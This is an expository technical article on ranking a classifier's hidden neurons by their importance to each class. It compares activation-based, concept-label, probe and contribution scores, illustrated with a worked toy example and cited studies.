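# Ranking neurons by their importance to each class of a classifier

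## What a class-wise neuron ranking is, and three questions it can answer

A classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A class-wise neuron importance ranking lists all of the classifier's hidden neurons separately for each class, sorted by a score for their importance to that class. The neurons at the top of the "hummingbird" list matter most, by the chosen measure, when the network labels a photograph as a hummingbird. Kulkarni and Weng (2024) use the term for image classifiers in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, and other researchers have scored neurons in much the same way in networks that process sound and text.

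The scores are per class because an overall score can hide a neuron's large effect on a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single neurons from AlexNet, an early and now obsolete image classifier that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. When one class in 365 loses 23 points, the average falls by about 0.06 points, and the same arithmetic applies to any classifier with many classes.

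### From an input to a decision

Each layer of a classifier turns the numbers from the layer before it into new numbers. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Here, a neuron is one value in a hidden layer, and its activation is the number it takes on a given input. In many networks, activations are never negative because the network replaces negative values with zero.

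Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map of values, one for each position. Most of this literature counts the whole map, or channel, as one neuron, and averages or sums over positions to get a single number. Terminology varies a lot, and Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021), in *PCACE*, use "unit", "filter", "channel" and "neuron" interchangeably because they see no consensus in the field.

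The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, feeds the output directly. For each class the network multiplies every activation in that layer by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the class's logit, its raw score:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\, a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{c,j}$ is the weight from that neuron to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It preserves their order, so the classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

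An invented classifier with three classes, four penultimate neurons and no biases illustrates all of this. The activations are averages over inputs of each class.

| Neuron | Activation on cat | Activation on dog | Activation on truck | Weight to cat | Weight to dog | Weight to truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| n2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| n3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
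| n4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

On the average cat input, the cat logit is 1.5 + 2.0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 3.6. The dog logit is 0 + 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.1, and the truck logit is 1.0, all of it from n4. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 59%, 36% and 4%. The network predicts "cat", whose logit is 0.5 higher than that of "dog".

A class-wise ranking starts from a table of scores with one row per neuron and one column per class. The table below uses one possible score, the amount each neuron adds to a class's logit (its weight times its activation) on the average input of that class.

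| Neuron | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| n2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| n3 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| n4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Sorting a column gives the ranking for that class: n2, n1, n4, n3 for cat, and n3, n2, n4, n1 for dog. Real tables are much bigger. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the full table for that layer has just over two million entries.

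Even that table is a summary, since a neuron's effect differs from one input to the next. Keeping every effect separate would take a three-dimensional array of inputs by neurons by logits. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, judged such an array intractable for ResNet-50. It would hold about 100 billion numbers for 50,000 images and a layer of 2,048 neurons. They instead recorded each neuron's effect on only the winning logit for each image. A class-wise ranking keeps all the classes but averages over the images.

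### Active, contributing, needed

Calling a neuron "important for cat" can mean at least three things: it is more active on cats than on other inputs, it adds a lot to the cat logit, or the network stops predicting "cat" without it. People easily confuse these meanings, and they lead to different answers in the invented classifier.

The first question is about activity, and the usual score is class selectivity, the difference between a neuron's mean activation on the class and its mean on the other classes, divided by the sum of the two. For cat, n1 has means of 3.0 and 0.15, which gives 0.905. The means for n2 are 2.0 and 1.1, which gives only 0.290, because n2 is just as active on dogs. So n1 ranks first for cat.

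Ranking the neurons by contribution reverses their order. On the average cat input, n2 adds 2.0 to the cat logit and n1 adds 1.5. Neuron n1 activates more strongly, but its weight is half that of n2.

Removing a neuron, also called ablation, means replacing its activation, usually with zero, and running the rest of the network as before. Without n2, the logits are cat 1.6, dog 1.1 and truck 1.0. The network still predicts "cat" by the same margin of 0.5, because n2 added 2.0 to both the cat and dog logits. So n2 does nothing to separate cats from dogs, even though it contributes the most to the cat logit. Without n1, the logits are cat 2.1, dog 3.1 and truck 1.0, and the prediction changes to "dog".

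| Neuron | Selectivity for cat | Contribution to cat logit | Cat's lead over dog without the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.905 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| n2 | 0.290 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| n3 | −0.474 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| n4 | −0.200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the row for n3, the activation on cats is positive, but the neuron lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit, so removing it makes the network more confident in the right answer. Activations alone cannot reveal this. Melander and colleagues point out that a highly active neuron can work against an output, and that only its contribution has a sign. They borrow two terms from neuroscience. A neuron's receptive field is what it responds to, and its projective field is its effect on what comes after it. Selectivity measures the receptive field, while contribution combines both.

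Selectivity agrees with the removal test in this example only because of the particular weights, so the example doesn't show that selectivity is the better guide to which neurons the network's output depends on. If n1's weight to the cat logit were zero, its selectivity would still be 0.905, even though no logit would depend on it.

Trained networks show similar gaps. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared ways of ranking neurons by a linguistic attribute and found that the information encoded in neurons is not the same as the information the model uses. More recent work puts numbers on the difference. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied models that listen to a person describing a picture and judge whether the speaker is cognitively healthy or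 impaired. They picked out the 0.5% of neurons whose firing differed most between the two classes. In three of the five models that qualified for the test, zeroing such sets moved the decisions far more than zeroing random sets of the same size. The most dramatic case was a set of "healthy" neurons in the model Kimi-Audio, whose removal flipped 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", against 16% for random neurons. (Most sets were less impressive: 7 of the 24 passed the significance test.)

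The same researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the diagnosis from a network's activations. It scored 0.92 to 0.97 on the selected neurons, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Probes on random neurons did about as well. Nearly every part of these networks carried information about the diagnosis, but only a few parts controlled the answer. There is therefore little reason to expect a ranking by information to match a ranking by control.

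An experiment on a language model provides a rough real-world counterpart to n1 and n2. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total, barely changed performance when they were the neurons with the highest average impact, but lowered it by 17.8% when they were the ones whose impact differed most between the target task and random text. The parallel is loose because the comparison was with random text and not with a rival class, but the high-average neurons do look a lot like n2, which is active on everything and so doesn't help much in telling one class from another.

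### What people do with the rankings

One use of a ranking is to explain a classifier's mistakes by showing which classes' neurons were affected. Kulkarni and Weng studied adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier give a wrong answer, on networks that sort small images into ten classes. Successful attacks lowered the activations of the neurons ranked highest for the true class and raised those of the neurons ranked highest for the wrong answer. Activations of the neurons for the other classes hardly changed.

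A class-wise ranking can also help find shortcuts. Singla and Feizi distinguish core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious features, which only tend to occur with it. Fingers, for example, are a spurious feature for the class "band aid". A network that relies on fingers can score well on a test set full of them and then fail on a band aid lying on a table. Someone who sees a finger neuron near the top of the "band aid" ranking can spot this problem, which test accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

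Rankings also guide edits. Kulkarni and Weng convert their table into ones for each class's top neurons and zeros for the rest. They run an image through the network once to get a provisional answer, then run it again, keeping little in one layer except the top neurons for that answer. This makes the network harder to attack. Any such edit risks collateral damage, meaning losses on other classes or abilities. For example, deleting n2 to weaken "cat" would also lower the dog logit by an average of 2.0 on dog inputs.

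These uses need different kinds of importance. Someone looking for shortcuts can start from the neurons' contributions and look at pictures, but deciding which neurons to delete requires knowing what happens when they are removed.

### Neurons that respond to several things

All of this is easier if each neuron represents one concept, but many do not. The 2020 essay *Zoom In* gives the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The essay examines whether cats and cars share some subtle visual feature that the neuron detects, and concludes that they do not. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition to the definition. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and intervening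 on it must change the network's behaviour on both.

A neuron can score high for two classes without being polysemantic. The invented n2 is equally important to cat and dog, but it might just detect fur. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, found 26 neurons that counted as class-specific for both classical music and jazz. A single concept, such as a piano, could likewise explain some of them.

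Researchers are still discussing why polysemantic neurons form. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a network stores each feature as a direction in activation space, and those directions are not aligned with the neurons' axes, the neurons will be polysemantic even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature.

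Polysemantic neurons cause problems mostly when people use a ranking, not when they compute it. A neuron's score can be correct even if the label someone gives it describes only part of what it does, and removing the neuron for the sake of one class can hurt an unrelated one. Some researchers have responded by turning from neurons to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. That may have been hasty, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) still uses neurons but assigns concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation, based on evidence that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes.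 Suppressing one range disturbed other concepts less than suppressing the whole neuron.

### Choices that come before any score

A researcher first has to pick a layer. The penultimate layer is popular because each logit is a sum of contributions from that layer's neurons, so each neuron's share is exact. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of vision transformers, scores neurons in the last block because it is closest to the decision. Kulkarni and Weng work late in the network because earlier layers extract features that every class needs, so masking neurons there is more likely to harm performance across classes.

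The ranking also depends on the inputs. Zhao and colleagues used 15 recordings per class, all of which the model classified correctly and with some confidence. Their rankings therefore give a clear picture of how the model works when it is right, but reveal little about its mistakes.

A related choice is whether "cat inputs" means inputs that are cats or inputs that the network classifies as cats. Kulkarni and Weng average over inputs grouped by true class, while Singla and Feizi group them by predicted class. With predicted classes, a dog misclassified as a cat counts towards the cat ranking. This is useful when looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut may have caused the misclassification.

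The last question is which neurons favor a class over a particular rival. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) separates "why P?" from "why P rather than Q?" and answers the latter by scoring effects on the difference between two logits. It scores visual concepts, but the same idea applies directly to neurons. On the average cat input, n1 to n4 contribute 1.5, 0, −1.0 and 0 to cat's lead over dog, for a total of 0.5. They contribute 1.5, 2.0, −0.4 and −0.5 to its lead over truck, for a total of 2.6. So n1 is the top neuron for "cat rather than dog" and n2 for "cat rather than truck". Removing n2 doesn't change the lead over dog but cuts the lead over truck from 2.6 to 0.6, which could change the prediction on an unusual cat photograph, perhaps one with a truck in the background.

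## Scoring neurons from their activations and from concept labels

The simplest way to rank neurons for each class is to observe their activations without changing the network. A researcher runs labelled inputs through the classifier, records each neuron's activation on each input, groups the activations by class, computes a statistic for every neuron and class, and sorts the neurons by that statistic within each class. One pass over the data usually gives the scores for all classes, so this approach also takes the least compute. In a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) counts as one input.

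Researchers can also group the inputs by concept labels, such as "striped" or "wheel". The procedure is the same, but they must then relate the concepts to the classes, and this step is the weak point of these methods.

### Statistics based on class labels

Let $\mu_{j,c}$ be the mean activation of neuron $j$ on inputs of class $c$, and $\mu_{j,\neg c}$ its mean over the other classes. Sorting by $\mu_{j,c}$ alone favours neurons that are active on everything. The class selectivity index corrects for this:

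$$\text{selectivity}(j,c)=\frac{\mu_{j,c}-\mu_{j,\neg c}}{\mu_{j,c}+\mu_{j,\neg c}}$$

If activations are never negative, the index runs from −1, for a neuron that does not activate on class $c$, to 1, for a neuron that activates only on class $c$. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues adapted it from neuroscience in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They computed it only for the class that activates each neuron most, which gives one number per neuron. Ranking neurons for each class requires the version that Zhou and colleagues use, which gives each neuron a value for every class.

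Morcos and colleagues point out that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score. The index also becomes less useful when there are many classes. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) measured 2,239 neurons in the penultimate layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For 1,487 of them, about two thirds, the index for the favourite class was above 0.9, meaning the neuron was at least 19 times as active on that class as on the rest. When so many neurons score this high, we learn little about any one of them from a high index.

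One neuron from an earlier layer had an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the data did not activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, and report that over 99% of the images above it showed something else. Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images, so even a neuron that responded to every monarch and to just 10% of the other images would respond to about 72,000 images of something else. The 99% figure is a good reason not to call this neuron a butterfly detector, but a much weaker reason to move it down the butterfly ranking, which only compares it with other neurons.

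Some scores use only the largest activations. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) collects the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most and weights each label by how strongly its image activates the neuron. This identifies neurons whose largest activations come mainly from one class, but ignores the smaller activations, which are the majority. The two approaches can give entirely different classes. For one AlexNet neuron in the study by Gale and colleagues, the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, while the selectivity index was highest for "monitor".

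Zhou and colleagues also compute a class correlation, which replaces the class label with the network's own output. If $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, the score is their ordinary correlation over a set of inputs:

$$\text{corr}(j,c)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_j-\bar a_j)(p_c-\bar p_c)\right]}{\sigma_{a_j}\,\sigma_{p_c}}$$

The bars denote means and the sigmas standard deviations. An image to which the network assigns a 50% probability of being a cat counts halfway towards "cat", whatever its true label. The score captures only linear relationships. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, $p_c$ is also close to zero on almost every input, so a few images can determine the result.

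Information gain drops the straight-line assumption. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used it to find neurons that separate prompts asking for a domain name or IP address from ordinary questions. They sorted each neuron's activations into eight bins with equal numbers of inputs and measured how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label:

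$$IG(j)=H(Y)-\sum_{b=1}^{8}P(b)\,H(Y\mid b)$$

Here $Y$ is the label (class $c$ or not) and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when both labels are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Suppose that half the inputs are cats, and that cats make up 90% of the inputs in each of a neuron's upper four bins and 10% in each of its lower four. The entropy within each bin is 0.469 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A neuron with the opposite pattern, inactive on cats and active on everything else, has the same gain, so finding neurons that are active on cats also requires checking the means.

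Rare classes cause another problem. If one input in 1,000 is a cat, the entropy of the label is only 0.011 bits. Even a perfect cat neuron can at best put all the cats in the top bin, where they make up 0.8% of the inputs. Finer bins at the top of the range, or a sample with more cats, would help.

Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales activations during training. Batch normalization lowered the neurons' class selectivity but raised the mutual information between activations and classes (the same quantity as information gain, computed over all the classes together). This is probably because more neurons carried information about several classes, which lowers the selectivity index.

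### Counting how often a neuron is active

Another option is to ignore the size of activations and count how often they are positive. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, did this to find neurons tied to particular languages in multilingual language models. Their score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), starts from the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $j$ is active:

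$$P_{j,k}=\Pr(a_j>0\mid \text{language } k)$$

They divide each neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one, and take the entropy of the result:

$$P'_{j,k}=\frac{P_{j,k}}{\sum_{m}P_{j,m}},\qquad \text{LAPE}_j=-\sum_k P'_{j,k}\log P'_{j,k}$$

For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 3% of the tokens in each of two other languages has shares of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Its LAPE is 0.37 with natural logarithms. Equal shares would give 1.10, so a low value means that the neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages.

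A neuron that is active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.03% of the others has the same LAPE as one active on 60% and 3%, because the division removes the neuron's overall activation rate. Tang and colleagues therefore apply two filters. They keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and assign each one to every language in which its activation probability exceeds a threshold. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, from 2023, the threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of a language's tokens. The filters kept about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Only 836 were assigned to English, compared with between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the six other languages.

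LAPE gives each neuron a single score for how specialised it is, but doesn't show which class it is specialised for. The second filter identifies the class. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to all of them if its entropy is low enough. Chinese and Japanese, for example, shared about a quarter of their neurons. Sorting each language's set by activation probability gives a ranking.

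Counting how often a neuron is active ignores how strongly it activates, so a neuron that is weakly active on all languages and very strongly active on one looks unselective. Tang and colleagues tried mean activations in place of probabilities, but switching off the neurons that this variant picked disturbed other languages more. The results also depend heavily on the thresholds, as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns. Filters can also leave a class with no neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* applies the method to sounds, and in a model trained with labels, only 49% of the classes in one set of speech recordings ended up with any neurons. Sorting neurons by a score never leaves a class's list empty, although the neurons at the top may not be very specific to that class.

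Researchers still use LAPE. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies it to both neurons and the learned directions of sparse autoencoders.

### PCACE: dependence on the class score

Averaging a convolutional neuron's activation map discards where in the image the neuron was active, but PCACE, a method by Casacuberta and colleagues, keeps every position. Its name combines principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses many variables into fewer, and alternating conditional expectation (ACE), a 1985 algorithm for finding non-linear relationships.

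To score a neuron for "Egyptian cat", they run several hundred images of Egyptian cats through the network and record the neuron's map and the cat logit for each. PCA compresses the maps into a smaller set of variables $x_1,\dots,x_p$. ACE then looks for a transformation $\theta$ of the logit and transformations $\phi_i$ of the variables that make the two sides match as closely as possible:

$$\theta(z_c)=\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i(x_i)+\varepsilon$$

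Here $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained part. The score is the absolute value of the correlation between the two transformed sides, so it lies between 0 and 1. In VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, the highest score for "Egyptian cat" was at most 0.32 in the first convolutional layer and over 0.65 in a late one.

The top neurons were often unexpected. In the first layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the neuron ranked second for "Egyptian cat" responded to whatever was next to the cat, while the neuron that consistently responded to the cat itself ranked last. Casacuberta and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons encode more than the class object.

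The choice of images may be a simpler explanation. They all showed Egyptian cats, so PCACE could only detect what makes the cat logit higher on some cat photographs than on others. A neuron that responded equally to every cat, and to nothing else, would score close to zero because its activation would not vary across the images, even if the classifier used it to tell cats from dogs. Casacuberta and colleagues mention that a mix of classes is possible, but suggest it for finding neurons that matter overall. Scoring neurons against the cat logit over such a mix would come closer to answering the question most people have in mind.

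A PCACE score also does not indicate the direction of a neuron's effect. In a network that predicts air pollution from photographs of London streets, for example, the second-ranked neuron detects trees, but the score does not show whether trees raise or lower the prediction. Because the method is so flexible, it can also find some dependence by chance in a few hundred images.

### Overlap with labelled regions

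The remaining scores in this family require concept labels. *Network Dissection* (2017) uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, including colours, materials, parts and objects. For each neuron, the method finds the activation threshold that only 0.5% of all map positions exceed. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, marks the positions above the threshold as the neuron's active region $M_j(x)$, and compares them with the labelled region $L_k(x)$ for concept $k$:

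$$\text{IoU}(j,k)=\frac{\sum_x |M_j(x)\cap L_k(x)|}{\sum_x |M_j(x)\cup L_k(x)|}$$

This intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area that either covers, with each area summed over all images before dividing. By convention, a neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

A cutoff of 4% sounds very low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of neurons reach it even in the best-performing network. Scores are low partly because the threshold fixes each neuron's active area at about 0.5% of all positions. If sky covers 10% of the positions, even a neuron that is active only on sky can't have an IoU above about 0.05. A concept that covers 1% allows values up to about 0.5. The scores can therefore be compared between neurons for one concept, but not between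 common and rare concepts for one neuron. *Network Dissection* also acknowledges that a neuron matching a concept missing from the collection will score badly.

The same score works for text, with words in place of image positions. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared it with five other methods in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They suspect that it sometimes selects neurons whose activations exceed the threshold regardless of the concept.

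### Probes and the probeless score

Overlap treats each neuron separately. A linear probe, here a logistic regression, looks at all of them together, and the researcher ranks the neurons by the absolute size of their weights $\theta_j$ in it. The training objective usually includes penalties on large weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i\mid a^{(i)})+\lambda_1\sum_j|\theta_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

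Here $a^{(i)}$ denotes the activations on input $i$, and $y_i$ indicates whether the concept is present. The first penalty is L1 and the second is L2.

The choice of penalty affects the ranking most when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and their weights in the probe must sum to 1. The L2 penalty is 1² = 1 if one neuron gets all the weight, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if the weight is split equally, so an L2 probe splits it and both neurons move down the ranking. The L1 penalty is 1 either way. In practice, neurons are rarely exact duplicates, so an L1 probe tends to put the weight on whichever is slightly better and set the other's weight to zero. The other neuron then ranks last, even though it carries nearly the same information.

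*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) combines both penalties, a method called the elastic net, to find single specialised neurons without losing groups of correlated ones. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) adds a way to choose how many neurons to keep. It retrains the probe on only the top neurons, adding more until the accuracy is close to that of a probe trained on every neuron.

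Antverg and Belinkov proposed doing without the probe. Their "probeless" score adds up the differences between a neuron's mean activations over all pairs of labels:

$$r_j=\sum_{c,c'}|\mu_{j,c}-\mu_{j,c'}|$$

This gives a single ranking for a whole attribute, such as tense, rather than one for each of its values. Fan and colleagues use a version that scores each concept separately, $\mu_{j,c}-\mu_{j,\neg c}$, without the absolute value. Omitting the absolute value makes a big difference, as the scores for "truck" in the invented classifier show.

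| Neuron | Mean on truck | Mean on other classes | Difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| n2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| n3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| n4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The plain difference ranks n4 first, and n4 is the only neuron with a nonzero weight to the truck logit. The absolute difference ranks n4 last and n2 first. Inactivity in n2 is good evidence that the input is neither a cat nor a dog. Probe rankings have the same ambiguity if they use absolute weights.

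Fan and colleagues measured how much these methods agree on the top neurons for parts of speech in the language model BERT. The elastic-net ranking shared up to 66% of its top neurons with the probeless ranking and up to 64% with the L1 ranking. The L2 ranking shared at most 29% with any other, while random picks shared less than 3%. In the last layer, the L1 and elastic-net rankings agreed much less with the consensus of all the methods, but the probeless ranking still agreed with it. They attribute this to the strong correlations between neurons in that layer, which would fit the problem with duplicates. This matters for class-wise rankings because so many of them use a late layer. However, agreement is only weak evidence that a ranking is right, because methods that all measure which information is available can all miss which information the network uses.

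### HINT: sharing credit within a probe

Probe weights are a poor measure of how much each neuron contributes when neurons work together. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) addresses this by scoring every neuron in a convolutional layer for a hierarchy of concepts, from ImageNet classes such as "husky" up to "canine", "mammal" and "animal".

The method first finds the regions of each image that matter for the concept. It computes how sensitive the network's output for the concept is to each position in the layer, scales these sensitivities to between 0 and 1, and keeps the positions with values of at least 0.5. It treats the other positions as background. People therefore don't have to mark the regions by hand.

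They then train a linear classifier for each concept to distinguish positions that belong to that concept from those that belong to other concepts or the background. Each classifier takes all the neurons' activations at one position as input.

Finally, they divide the credit for that classifier's output among the neurons with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's result among its members. For a neuron $d$, they repeatedly pick a random set $S$ of other neurons, leave those intact and randomise the rest. They compare the output of the concept classifier $L_e$ with $d$ intact and with $d$ randomised too, refitting the classifier each time:

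$$\phi_{d,e}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{r}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(L_e^{S_i\cup d}(r)-L_e^{S_i}(r)\right)\right|$$

The outer sum runs over $N$ positions $r$, and $M$ is the number of random sets. A neuron that helps only in combination with others can still get a high score. Like absolute probe weights, the score has no sign.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores by training new classifiers on only 20 neurons and using them to locate objects in photographs. Neurons with high Shapley values did better than neurons with large probe weights or neurons chosen at random. Some neurons also ranked high for unlikely pairs of classes. One neuron in VGG-19 scored high for both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to the wheels of cars.

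HINT can rank neurons for each class directly because the bottom level of the hierarchy consists of the network's own classes. It can't rank them for anything below that level, such as wheels or other parts. A more basic limitation is that HINT scores neurons by their contribution to the output of the added classifier. Apart from the choice of regions, the calculation doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with the neuron.

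### From concepts to classes

Most concept scores need an extra step before they can rank neurons for a class. One simple way is to multiply each neuron's score for a concept, $s_{j,k}$, by the concept's relevance to the class, $r_{k,c}$, and add up the products:

$$S_{j,c}=\sum_k s_{j,k}\,r_{k,c}$$

The relevance might come from common sense (bedrooms contain beds), from counting how often labels occur together, or from measurements on the network.

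A neuron can respond to a concept that helps the network recognise a class without responding to the class itself. Suppose a neuron responds to wheels, but mainly to those of bicycles, and that wheels help the network recognise ambulances. The formula gives the neuron a high score for "ambulance", although it may not activate on any ambulance in the data. Gale and colleagues found something similar among neurons that *Network Dissection* had ranked highest for "bus" in three networks. A common standard for calling a neuron a bus detector is that buses make up at least 75% of its 60 most activating images. None of these neurons met it, and at least one had no buses among its 60 images.

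Concept labels can just as easily lead people to overlook classes that a neuron matters for. When Zhou and colleagues removed an AlexNet neuron that responds to trade signs on a white background, the network became significantly worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which few people would have predicted from the label.

Linking a neuron's concept to a class therefore needs separate evidence. Labelled data is enough to check whether the neuron responds to the concept on inputs of that class. But as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out, overlap can't show whether the network uses that response to choose the class. Showing that requires measuring the neuron's contribution to the logit or running an experiment that removes the neuron.

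### Sample size, balance, scale and sign

Sample sizes vary widely across studies. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language, Casacuberta and colleagues used 300 to 500 images per class, and Fan and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than 200 examples. The error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. If a neuron's activations have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, 15 inputs give an error of about 26% and 300 inputs about 6%. Rarely active neurons need more inputs. Chance affects the top of a ranking most, because some of the thousands of noisy scores being sorted are high by luck, so it's worth checking the top neurons on new inputs.

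When classes are imbalanced, a neuron's selectivity depends on how its activations on the other classes are averaged. Zhou and colleagues average over classes, while Gale and colleagues average over all images outside the class. In the invented classifier, n2 has a selectivity of 0.290 for cat by the first method. If the data contained nine dogs for every truck, the second method would give 0.047, because n2 is as active on dogs as on cats. Fan and colleagues avoid a related problem when training probes by drawing equal numbers of examples with and without the concept.

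Some scores depend on the scale of a neuron's activations, which is arbitrary. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, multiplying a neuron's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change any output. Doing this to n4 would raise its mean activation on cats from 1 to 10 and put it at the top of the cat ranking by that measure. It would also rank first by absolute difference in means, with 5.0 against 2.85 for n1. Its selectivity would stay at −0.2, and its correlation and information gain wouldn't change either. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation first solves the problem for mean activations, probeless scores and probe weights.

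The selectivity index has a different weakness, because it assumes that activations are never negative. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) states this assumption and measures activations only after negative values have been set to zero. Many newer networks, including most transformers, use functions such as GELU that can output small negative values. If a neuron's mean activation is 0.2 on the class and −0.1 elsewhere, the index is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, far outside its range. If the means are −0.1 and −0.3, the index is −0.5, even though the neuron is more active on the class.

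*Feature contamination* (2024) fixes the formula by using absolute values in the denominator, plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. This keeps the index within range, but the result is almost exactly 1 whenever the class mean is positive and the comparison mean is negative. A neuron with means of 0.01 and −0.01 gets almost the same score as one with means of 5 and −5. Dividing the difference between the means by the neuron's standard deviation avoids this and also corrects for differences in scale between neurons.

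## Scoring neurons by what they add to a class's score

Contribution scores credit each neuron with part of a class's logit, so unlike activation scores, they depend on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. In the penultimate layer, the network's weights determine how to divide the logit among neurons. In earlier layers, there are several reasonable ways to divide it, and they can rank the same neurons differently.

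### Weight times activation in the penultimate layer

On a single input, neuron $j$ contributes exactly $w_{c,j}\,a_j$ to the logit of class $c$. A score for the whole class needs an average over inputs. Singla and Feizi average over the set $X_c$ of images that the network predicts as class $c$:

$$I_{j,c}=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c} w_{c,j}\,a_j(x)=w_{c,j}\,\bar a_{j,c}$$

The weight comes out of the sum because it is the same for every image. Computing the scores for class $c$ therefore takes only the mean activations and one row of the weight matrix. The scores of all the neurons plus the bias add up exactly to the mean logit of class $c$ on those images.

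Singla and Feizi used the score to pick five neurons per class for people to inspect. An earlier method picked neurons by their mutual information with the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that a network can classify every image correctly by using a shortcut, which leaves no mistakes for that method to use.

Unlike an activation score, the activation multiplied by the weight has a sign and doesn't depend on the neuron's scale. The sign matters in practice. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a small transformer that separates two classes of elliptic curves and ranks 512 of its neurons by how strongly their weights affect the difference between the two logits. Several of the important neurons were more active on one class although their weights favoured the other, so rankings by activation and by contribution would list them under different classes.

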